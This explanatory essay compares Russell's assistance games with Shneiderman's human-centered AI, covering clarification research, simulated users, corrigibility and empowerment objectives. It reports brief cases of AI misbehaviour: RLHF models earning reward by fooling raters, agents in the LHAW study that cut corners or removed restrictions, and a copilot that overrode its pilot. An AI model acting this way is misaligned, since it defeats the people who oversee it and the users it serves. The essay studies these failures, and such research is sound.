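An assistance game of this kind has a harder time accounting for whether people enjoyed the building or learned from it. Here θ is a grid of blocks, so it cannot represent a player's wish to build the roof herself. The reward removes the assistant's motive to shut the player out, but it also treats her work and the assistant's as interchangeable. An assistant that builds a quarter of the house may take away some of the fun for someone who plays Minecraft for the pleasure of building. Designers could add a term for who places each block, but the assistant would then have to learn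 how much each player cared about it, as with the robot arm and the wish to steer.

### From blocks to messages

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. Raters typically judge one answer at a time, so the model has little reason to ask a question whose benefit comes later. The model can also earn rewards by fooling the rater.

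In the proposed game, the actions are messages and θ is a written description of a task. A second language model plays the user, who knows the task, and a third judges at the end whether the assistant has completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since it has to discover the task. It would gain nothing by misleading the user, because the judge checks the result against the description. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would have to look for bugs that the user would miss. The plan depends on a judge that the assistant cannot fool and a simulated user who behaves like a real one.

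Later work has built parts of this. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, describes an assistant that records a user's possible goals as sentences in ordinary language, each with a probability. The user can therefore read what the assistant has inferred about her goals, which would meet one of Shneiderman's demands.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversational assistance game to decide when an assistant should ask the user a question. The program lists a few things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to several possible questions, estimates how much each answer would improve its response, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if doing so still comes out better than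 acting immediately.

The calculation also takes into account that the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. Asking is then worth 9. If the assistant's first response is final, guessing is worth only 5. But if the user can correct a wrong draft, and doing so subtracts 1.5, guessing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8.5, or 9.25, so the assistant should write the draft. The assistant has more reason to ask before deleting files, because a correction may come too late.

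In a simulated household, the program satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to think. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the program with real users.

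*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the parts the programmer would predictably have written anyway and leaves her the decisions that most affect the result. It does this without guessing at her goals. The experiments covered only competitive programming problems.

### Practicing on simulated users

The best-known attempt to train a language model over whole conversations is *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which had one model play the user and rewarded another for replies that led to better results several turns later. On ambiguous questions of a kind it had not trained on, the resulting model asked for clarification 53 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the original model. It also asked more unnecessary questions, and it failed to answer clear questions directly 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent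 for the original.

In a study of 201 real people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM still raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well, and people complained that it kept asking the same ones. One CollabLLM user also had to repeat information.

But Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found no such gain from a similar approach. They trained one assistant with a language model instructed to act like a user, and another with a model trained on real users' messages. In a writing study, 283 participants preferred the first assistant to an untrained one 51 percent of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the second to the untrained one 58 percent of the time. The first assistant had improved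 greatly with the simulated user it trained on, so its developers could easily have thought it was better.

Suh and colleagues used smaller models and a different reward, which may explain why their result differs from that of Wu and colleagues. They found that a larger model of real users helped, but a larger role-playing model didn't. This agrees with the Minecraft result, where assistants did better after practicing with players that imitated real people.

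Language models are too cooperative when they play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users gave all their information at the start, seldom objected to mistakes and made the service agent look more successful than it was with people. The best simulated user scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more positive, describing simulated users as an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. A simulated user might be good enough for ranking finished assistants but not for training them, because training rewards an assistant for exploiting the simulated user's quirks.

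Models have become better at noticing vague requests. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 86 percent of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering 84 percent of the time. But *LHAW* (2026) left information out of long tasks and found that some agents cut corners or removed restrictions. Asking also doesn't help if the user can't answer the question, as *Asking What Matters* (2026) emphasizes for software projects.

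### Satisfied users who check less

A good question can have a drawback that the assistant's calculation leaves out. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks.

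| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood by it and were more satisfied. They were most easily misled on the topics it had asked about, accepting 60 percent of its answers when the error was on one of those topics, compared with 43 percent when the error was elsewhere. The questions also made the assistant's answers fit people's preferences better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

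These results make acceptance poor evidence of success for an assistant that learns from behavior. If half of its answers were faulty, an acceptance would raise the probability that an answer was correct from 0.5 to only 0.59 with questions and 0.61 without them. An assistant that took each acceptance as approval would learn to repeat its mistakes. Shneiderman would make answers easier to check, perhaps by listing each requirement beside the part of the answer that meets it.

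### When people and AI do better together

Whether people gain from working with AI depends on the comparison. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments, mostly with older systems that classified things or made predictions. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the combinations lost on decisions and gained on creating content, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain.

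A person working with an AI can be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a doctor 70 percent, and she overrules it in a random fifth of cases. Together they are right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70, or 86 percent of the time. That is 16 points better than the doctor alone and 4 points worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, she has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong.

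Newer AI shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, which fits Shneiderman's preference for dividing control, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation across very different studies.

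People may also need a chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't.

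These averages are of little use for judging assistance games, because a comparison with AI working alone makes sense only if the AI could do the task alone. An AI could make a diagnosis alone, since whether the diagnosis is right doesn't depend on who makes it. But in the Minecraft game, only the player knows which house to build, so even an AI that built perfectly couldn't do the task without her.

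## The Berkeley and Stanford centers and why their names sound alike

The Minecraft assistant came from Russell's group at Berkeley, where he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. Less than three years later, Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The abbreviations differ by one letter, but the founders had different worries and gave different reasons for the names. Shneiderman belonged to neither center and uses "human-centered" more narrowly than Stanford does.

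### A center for the problem of control

CHAI started with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) dates the grant to August 29, 2016. Open Philanthropy made the grant because it wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field and knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI, according to its own *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016).

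Most of the topics planned for the new center concerned human values. Its researchers might study how a machine could learn values from text and video, or how it should pursue goals that depend on loosely defined words such as "health" and "death". They might also ask what people's inconsistency implies about their values, and how to weigh one person's values against another's.

CHAI says in its mission statement that AI research seems likely to produce machines more capable than people at a wide range of tasks. People cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and some could do irreversible harm. CHAI therefore wants to turn the field away from machines that can achieve arbitrary objectives and toward machines whose behavior is provably beneficial. Because what counts as beneficial depends on what people are like, the work also has to draw on the social sciences.

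Neither the grant announcement nor the mission statement explains the word "compatible". In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) called the off-switch theorem a first step toward "human-compatible AI" and said that he was trying to change the definition of AI. He was more explicit in *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI*, a March 2022 interview with the Finnish research institute HIIT. "Compatibility is about value alignment," he said, but added that machines would never achieve it because they would never fully understand everyone's preferences. The name therefore describes a goal that Russell thinks machines can only approach.

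### Stanford's three principles

The idea for Stanford's institute dates from the summer of 2016, the same summer as CHAI's grant. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost, trace it to a conversation in Li's driveway in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), and they do not mention Berkeley. Li was troubled that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of underrepresented groups. She wanted philosophers, historians and behavioral scientists to help shape the technology.

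Li presented the name to the public in March 2018 in a *New York Times* article, which also appeared as Google's *How to make AI that's good for people*. She wrote that there is nothing "artificial" about AI, since people make it, intend it to behave like them and feel its effects. She concluded that human concerns should guide it, and called this approach human-centered AI. Synced's *Stanford University Launches Human-Centered AI Institute* (2019) credits her with coining the concept in that article. Li did not claim this herself, and Russell told HIIT that the notion of human-centered AI or computing had been around for a long time.

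Accounts differ on when the institute began because Stanford announced it in stages. Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018) announced an initiative to create it that October, and the institute formally launched on March 18, 2019. An interviewer for New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics* (2019) said it was founded in 2016, but Li corrected her, saying that the groundwork began in early 2017.

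The launch announcement sets out three principles and capitalizes a key word in each, so that together they spell the institute's initials:

- *Human*: researchers should study and forecast AI's impact on people and guide its development accordingly.
- *Augment*: AI should extend what people can do, not replace them.
- *Intelligence*: researchers should develop machine intelligence as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence.

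Shneiderman shares the principle about augmenting people, but the one about intelligence fits poorly with his advice. Li's 2018 article describes a program in her lab that captioned a photograph "a man riding a horse" and missed that both were bronze sculptures. She wants AI to learn more from neuroscience and psychology, so that it notices context and responds with more empathy. Shneiderman accepts emulating human behavior as a scientific goal, but thinks designers are wrong to apply it to products. Li also hopes machines can be people's "partners", a word Shneiderman rejects.

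Stanford's agenda was broad from the start. By its launch, the institute had funded about 50 projects on subjects including biased algorithms, the future of work, intensive care and refugee placement. It still covers a similar range. In November 2026, Stanford HAI awarded $3.5 million to seven teams working in medicine, science, law and education. That month it also published news about a video system that monitors intensive-care patients for early signs of delirium, and reported that more than a third of 2026 civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt-collection cases, show signs of AI use.

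Berkeley's center has kept to a narrower subject. CHAI (2022) said in its progress report that it aims for provably beneficial systems that people can control even when the systems match or exceed human decision-making. The 2025 Minecraft assistant continued the original plan to have machines learn people's preferences from their behavior. In 2026, Russell explained why he now regrets the word "alignment", which he had used to define compatibility.

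### How interface researchers came to the name

Wei Xu, who published a framework for human-centered AI in 2019, takes the name from human-centered design, a movement that he says arose because companies designed computers mainly for experts during the personal computer boom of the 1980s. He thinks AI is now repeating the pattern, and that the consequences will be more severe if designers neglect people again.

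Shneiderman's main papers on human-centered AI followed in 2020 and his book in 2022. In his 2021 essay, he wrote that a growing community of AI researchers was already using the name, and he did not claim to have invented it. His plainest reason for the name is in the description of a tutorial he gave that year, which presents human-centered AI as a combination of AI algorithms with "human-centered thinking". In the introduction to his book, he adds that machines are in charge in both the dreams and the nightmares about AI in popular culture, and that he wanted a name for a third possibility, in which people are in charge.

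The name also gave Shneiderman a position to argue for. The University of Maryland's *Shneiderman Proposes Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* reports that he thought a 2020 *New York Times* profile of him was good, except that it portrayed him as a critic of AI. He described himself as an advocate of human-computer interaction and said he much preferred to take positive positions.

Stanford uses "human-centered" more broadly than Shneiderman does. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, Li applies the term to individuals, communities and society. She warns that higher productivity does not automatically bring shared prosperity. Suppose a design program lets one illustrator do the work of five, and she can direct and undo everything it does. The program would score high on both automation and human control on Shneiderman's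 square. Stanford's researchers would also ask what happened to the other four illustrators. Shneiderman does look beyond the user when he calls for regulators, auditors and insurers, but their main job in his scheme is to make products reliable and safe.

### What practitioners mean by "human-centered"

People who build AI do not put control first either. For *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Aung Pyae reviewed 81 definitions, reduced their attributes to 26 with the help of a panel of experts, and had 120 AI practitioners and specialists rate how important each one was on a seven-point scale. Some of the results were:

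| Attribute | Meaning in the survey | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | Ethical principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy | 5.91 | 1.08 |
| Human benefits | Better quality of life and well-being | 5.75 | 1.07 |
| Human trust | Confidence that the system is reliable and ethical | 5.72 | 1.15 |
| Usability | Ease and efficiency of use | 5.48 | 1.11 |
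| Human control | Authority to oversee, intervene and direct | 5.38 | 1.45 |
| Empathy | Understanding users' emotions and needs | 5.29 | 1.40 |

Practitioners rated control only about half a point below values, so this doesn't mean they think control is unimportant. But they disagreed more about control than about values, and the term clearly doesn't usually carry Shneiderman's emphasis on control.

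Russell uses "values" differently from Pyae's list, where "human values" has the top rating. In his TED talk, he said he meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like, not "touchy-feely, goody-goody values". His program is closer to a less prominent item on the list, "user models", which are a machine's representations of its users' preferences and behavior. So some definitions of human-centered AI already include a machine that learns what people want.

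### Different fears

One explanation for the split is that the founders feared different things, and their own words support it. Li told New America that around 2014 she saw two crises in AI. One was the talk of Terminators and the doom of humanity, which prominent people were encouraging. The other was the lack of diversity, which she lived with every day and called the real crisis. She was for a long time the only woman on the faculty of Stanford's AI lab, and women made up at best 10 percent of the technical people at conferences. Russell told HIIT that if people gave the wrong objectives to machines more intelligent than themselves, the future of the human race would be at stake.

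The dangers Shneiderman listed in his 2021 essay had already happened. They included stock market crashes, failures of autonomous missile systems, deaths involving self-driving cars, and biased decisions about mortgages and parole. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of *Human Compatible*, Dihal (2020) admired Russell's explanations but objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about urgent problems such as algorithmic injustice.

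Her argument rested partly on timing, since she considered superintelligence within our children's lifetime a much smaller risk than catastrophic warming or a world war. That part has held up poorly, as by October 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was writing that frontier systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Her point that present harms are neglected holds regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

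Different fears about AI help explain how the two programs began, but they are a weaker explanation for why researchers still work apart. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The survey asked how serious and how near several risks were, including biased decisions, the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. Technical researchers and those who study AI's social effects broadly agreed on how serious each risk was. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference that brings the two groups together, so researchers who don't attend it may disagree more.

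### Which humans, and in what role

People also have different roles in the two programs. Russell treats a person's choices as evidence of what that person wants. After his TED talk, the host asked whether a robot could just obey anyone who tried to switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell answered, and gave an example much like that of the toddler in the autonomous car. Shneiderman wants people to be in charge of a machine and responsible for what it does. He thinks the phrase "human in the loop" suggests grudging acceptance of human control, and would replace it with "humans in the group; computers in the loop".

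Russell's machine also has to consider people other than its user. In one of his examples, a man's meeting with a secretary-general clashes with an anniversary dinner he forgot, so his digital assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. In another, a household robot refuses to cook for its hungry owner and leaves to help people in South Sudan, who need it more. Russell offers both as mistakes in weighing one person's preferences against another's. A tool built on Shneiderman's plan would do neither unless someone told it to. But if a user wanted to delay the plane, the tool would do little to prevent it unless its designers had foreseen the request.

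The "human" in Russell's "human-compatible" is humanity, while in Shneiderman's "human-centered" it is primarily the person operating the machine. Russell is closer here to Stanford, with its concern for communities and society, than either is to Shneiderman. The founders' writings document these roles well, but it is an inference that the roles kept the programs apart. The difference may instead have come from the kinds of machine each founder had in mind.

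### Theorems and user studies

Shneiderman's own explanation is a clash he sees between two methods, Aristotle's rationalism and Leonardo da Vinci's close observation. He has been on both sides. As a student of mathematics and physics, he wrote enthusiastically about AI. He began to change his mind when he taught data processing at a community college and saw people struggle in different ways with things he found obvious. Later, he surprised his computer science colleagues by working with a psychologist, Richard Mayer, who trained him to run experiments on people. He now also relies on case studies that follow users at their own work for weeks.

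CHAI's work combines mathematical proof with research on people. Russell told the TED audience that "with suitable use of Greek symbols" his group could prove that a robot unsure of its objective benefits people. CHAI's founding team also included the psychologist Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan, who works on human-robot interaction and helped write the papers on the paperclip and off-switch games. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their Minecraft assistant on real players. On the human-centered side, Shneiderman argues for his two-dimensional square mostly with chosen examples rather than experiments.

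Bo and colleagues found that today's researchers differ in method, though the study did not sort them into Russell's and Shneiderman's programs. They asked researchers how useful studies with people would be against each risk, compared with methods that need no participants, such as automated benchmarks. Researchers who study AI's social side rated studies with people 0.74 points higher than methods without participants. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, who also collaborated least with other disciplines. Every group valued research with people more than it practiced it.

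The reasons were often mundane. Respondents named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and lack of access to participants, and the groups did not differ significantly on these. One researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a neuroscience study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000. A woman in a highly theoretical group also worried about her reputation, fearing that colleagues would dismiss any human studies she did as "woman" research.

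The survey also found that the preference for studies with people was 0.33 points smaller when the risk lay in the future, about the same as the effect of being a technical researcher. Together, the two effects would leave a technical researcher considering a grave future risk with almost no preference (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09). This makes sense, because a usability study requires a machine that already exists. Part of what Shneiderman attributes to philosophy may come from studying future machines.

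### Machines that may surpass people

CHAI's mission statement is about machines that outperform people across a wide range of tasks, while Shneiderman's examples are mostly cameras, elevators and other products already in use. Shneiderman also denied, in a 2021 essay, that machines acting on their own could in any meaningful sense surpass people's intelligence, creativity and responsibility, or replace people.

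The part about responsibility does not depend on what machines can do, because people can hold a company or an operator responsible for even very clever software. The part about intelligence becomes harder to defend as machines outperform people at more tasks. If that part is wrong, Shneiderman's designs will need to let a user supervise a machine whose plans she cannot follow, a problem he has not had to solve with thermostats. If machines remain controllable tools, much of Russell's work addresses a danger that will not arise.

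According to Maryland Today's *AI Needs Pragmatists and Blue-Sky Visionaries*, Shneiderman argued in a 2022 essay that people should heed both hopeful and dark views of AI, though the dark ones it mentions are about privacy and political tyranny. Russell's warnings are about human survival. In October 2025, he supported a public statement on superintelligence but denied that it called for a ban in the usual sense. The Daily Beast quotes him describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers believe has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

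### What they make of each other's ideas

Russell gave his 2022 interview with HIIT before a keynote at a conference on intelligent user interfaces, where Shneiderman had taught a three-hour tutorial the previous year. Russell said there was "a lot of overlap" between his approach and the thinking of interface researchers. He called human-centered AI an old notion and said his group was trying to give it a specific technical meaning that would guarantee human control. He did not mention Shneiderman. By this account, the names sound alike because human-compatible AI is an attempt to make human-centered AI precise.

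Russell also pointed out, using an example an interface researcher might give, that a menu lets a person tell a computer what she wants in a restricted form. Much of the communication between people and ordinary interfaces, he said, is about preferences. Shneiderman has since proposed something similar for chatbots. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a March message to his mailing list, Shneiderman (2026) observes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. He would let people begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with buttons and sliders for goals, tones and formats. AI could set the defaults and make recommendations.

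Choosing a good default requires guessing what the user wants, which is the problem Russell's theory addresses. In Shneiderman's design, moving a slider from "formal" to "friendly" changes the letter. A machine on Russell's plan would also treat the move as evidence of what the user wants, and might start the next letter in a friendly tone. That would suit someone who always writes to friends, but it could embarrass someone whose next letter was to a judge, unless the panel showed her the new setting before she sent it.

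In his message, Shneiderman argues with Ryen White and Chirag Shah, two researchers who study search, rather than with Russell. He had told Shah that only people have intentions, and that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed about what machines are but thought the phrase understated what they do. He replied that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn, because people deploy them as if they had agency. He still liked the word "supertool", and suggested that researchers hold a competition instead of writing another paper about frameworks. The goal would be to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

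## The block-building robot and attempts to join the two programs

Russell treats a button press as evidence of what a person wants, while Shneiderman treats it as a command. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University, describes a small building game from July 2026 in which a robot that reasons carefully enough about the evidence ends up obeying a move as though it were a command. "Corrigible" here means open to correction.

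### Two shapes and one move

A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. Both new blocks belong at the side of the stack for the wide shape, while the tall shape has one at the side and one on top, added in either order. Both players gain 1 point for each correctly placed block and lose 1 point for each misplaced block.

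Suppose the robot reads the person's move as that of someone working alone, as inverse reinforcement learning does. Researchers sometimes call such a robot *literal*. Someone building the wide shape alone would always put the next block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone could start with either block, so she would put it at the side half the time. If b is the probability that the robot gave the wide shape beforehand, a block at the side raises it to

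b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

At b = 0.3, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it. Her best first move is to place a block at the side, since a block on top counts against the wide shape. The formula then gives the wide shape a probability of 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape.

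This happens whenever b is below one third. Assuming that people are more rational doesn't help the robot, because even a perfectly rational person building the tall shape alone has no reason to prefer either order.

### Reading the move as a signal

Lazarski and Fisac's own robot assumes that the person is thinking about her helper. It imagines someone who expects a literal robot and picks the move that will work out best for her. The imagined literal robot usually chooses the better action but sometimes slips, following the Boltzmann formula. With b at 0.3 and the literal robot's β at 1, the person's two moves have these average values:

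| Her move | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If she wants the wide shape, she should play at the side. If she wants the tall one, she should play on top, because that move leaves the literal robot in no doubt. A robot that follows this reasoning can take "side" to mean wide and "top" to mean tall, so it can identify her goal after one move, no matter how unlikely it thought that goal was. The argument depends on the literal robot's slips. Without them, the literal robot would build the tall shape after either move, and someone who wanted the wide shape would have no reason to prefer one move to the other.

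Lazarski and Fisac prove that this pair of policies is the best possible, but only for some games. Each goal must have signalling moves that no other goal shares, and signalling must not make the person do her own part of the task worse. The proof also takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. The paperclip game fails both signalling conditions, since it has only three moves for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 the human gives up a little value to teach the robot. When all the conditions hold, finding the solution takes no more computation than planning for a known goal.

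Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculation, without human participants. Small departures from perfect rationality affect the result. Suppose the robot also allows for slips in the person's choices. With her β at 1, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the wide shape only from 0.3 to 0.49, and it builds the wrong shape. With her β at 5, the belief rises to 0.93.

People may also not signal. Suppose 30 percent of them want the wide shape and everyone plays as though working alone. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 70 percent of the time. The signal-reading robot builds the right shape for everyone who wants the wide one but for only half of those who want the tall one, so it is right 65 percent of the time. It does better than the literal robot if more than one person in seven signals. If only 10 percent want the wide shape, though, more than three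 quarters of people have to signal before it does better.

Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised this kind of worry. They answer that the signal-reading robot responds more to what a person does than the literal robot does, even when its model of her is wrong. Someone who gets the wide shape by accident can put her block on top next time, whereas the literal robot would give her the same result again.

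### Measuring control in bits

Lazarski and Fisac call their robot's strategy "maximally empowering". *Empowerment* measures how many different outcomes a person can reliably bring about through her actions. Formally, it is the *mutual information* between her actions and the resulting state, maximized over the probabilities with which she chooses each action. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the action. If each action fully determines the outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach.

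The block game illustrates this if only the finished shape counts as the outcome. With the literal robot and b at 0.3, both of her moves lead to the tall shape, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With a robot that always reads her signal correctly, she can get either shape, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the robot misread her signal one time in ten, she would have about 0.53 bits, and if it misread her signal half the time, she would have none.

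Empowerment differs from getting what she wants. At b = 0.3, the literal robot gives 70 percent of people the right shape, but none of them has any control over it. Empowerment also differs from felt control, which most of the robot-arm studies measured.

### Assistants that try to increase empowerment

An assistant could aim to empower a person directly instead of guessing at her goals. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's reward. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two of the others lead to the same place, so the robot only needs to open two doors to give her access to every place she could reach.

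They tested the idea on a grid where four blocks surrounded a simulated person and were too heavy for her to move. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where she was going.

| Assistant | Trials in which she reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from candidates that omit the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
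| Infers the goal, treating every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-guessing assistants failed by pushing a block onto the square she wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made progress. An assistant that valued her empowerment would have moved the block away. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring goals works better when there are few possible goals and the assistant knows what they are, and they suggest combining the two methods.

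They also had 20 people land a spacecraft in a video game with the help of a software copilot that was not given the landing site's location. People landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one whose reward included a rough substitute for empowerment. The second copilot mostly steadied the craft. People agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier, but their ratings of control did not differ significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

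Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed the measure to *effective empowerment*, which measures how much the way the person actually acts influences what happens. This gives an assistant less reason to open up possibilities the person would never use. They tested it in the cooking game *Overcooked* and in harder versions of Du and colleagues' grid.

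*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the same idea to a coding assistant. Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained the assistant to continue a program only while a language model assigned the continuation a high probability. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, and the assistant must stop before their product falls below 0.8. The product is 0.85 after three words and 0.34 after four, so the assistant writes three and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

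Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 word fragments at a time. They preferred the trained assistant 78 percent of the time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from it. These results support training an assistant when to stop. They are weaker evidence for empowerment as a theory, because predictability only sets an upper limit on how much a choice influences the rest of the program. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict even though it hardly matters. Very important choices can also be easy to predict, such as a standard line that stores a password unencrypted.

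### Options people don't want, and options other people lose

When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the pilot tried to land but the copilot overrode him or her and hovered, because a craft in the air can go in more directions than one on the ground. Most goals close off options, as landing does. Alice deliberately gave up some of hers when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would have a reason to ignore that first request.

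The measure also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A working off switch would give the toddler in the autonomous car more options. A designer could exclude harmful outcomes or weight some outcomes more heavily than others, but she would then be making the judgments about people's preferences that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant serving one user can also take power from a bystander who shares the space. Suppose two people can each reach two exits, so each has 1 bit. A robot moves obstacles out of its user's way and into the bystander's path. The user can now reach eight exits and has 3 bits, while the bystander can reach only one and has 0. Their total has risen from 2 bits to 3, so an assistant that maximized the total would move the obstacles this way.

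*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining people's empowerment using methods from social choice theory, which studies how to weigh many people's interests in one decision. A rule that gave most weight to whoever had the least power would prohibit the robot's rearrangement of the obstacles. Using empowerment means a machine doesn't have to guess what one person wants, but the proposal still requires designers to assume a model of how people in general behave given their goals, and to decide whose options count.

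### The interface as a set of signals

One way to reconcile the programs is to treat an interface as part of an assistance game. The game already includes a list of actions the human can take, and a designer who adds a button, a slider or an undo command extends that list. Russell's remark that a menu lets people communicate their preferences fits this view. Ellis and colleagues similarly describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, with empowerment as a proxy for the unknown reward.

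The block game supports this view. The signal-reading robot effectively turns the two places for a block into two buttons, "wide" and "tall". Real buttons with those labels would work better, because the person could read what they meant instead of working out what the robot would infer. On this view, Shneiderman's principles would be advice about which signals to include. Designers could in turn use assistance games to find out when the available signals leave a person unable to get what she wants.

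However, Shneiderman also wants some commands to work regardless of what the machine believes, which limits the robot's actions rather than adding to the human's. An assistance game can include such a limit, but there is no reason for it within the game, because if the model is correct, taking options away from the robot can never improve the best result the two players can achieve together. A guaranteed stop button is needed because the model may be wrong, as in Carey's example of the mistyped sign. Assistance games can therefore describe both kinds of machine, but the choice between them depends on how much designers trust the model.

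### Different designs for different stakes

Another proposal is to use each program where it works best. Maes and Shneiderman came close to agreeing on this in 1997, when she defended agents for recommending web pages and he was thinking of cockpits. Du and colleagues' results suggest a similar division based on how much information the machine has about the possible goals. The choice also depends on how easily mistakes can be undone. An assistant that guesses which font someone wants can be wrong often, as long as the user can change it back.

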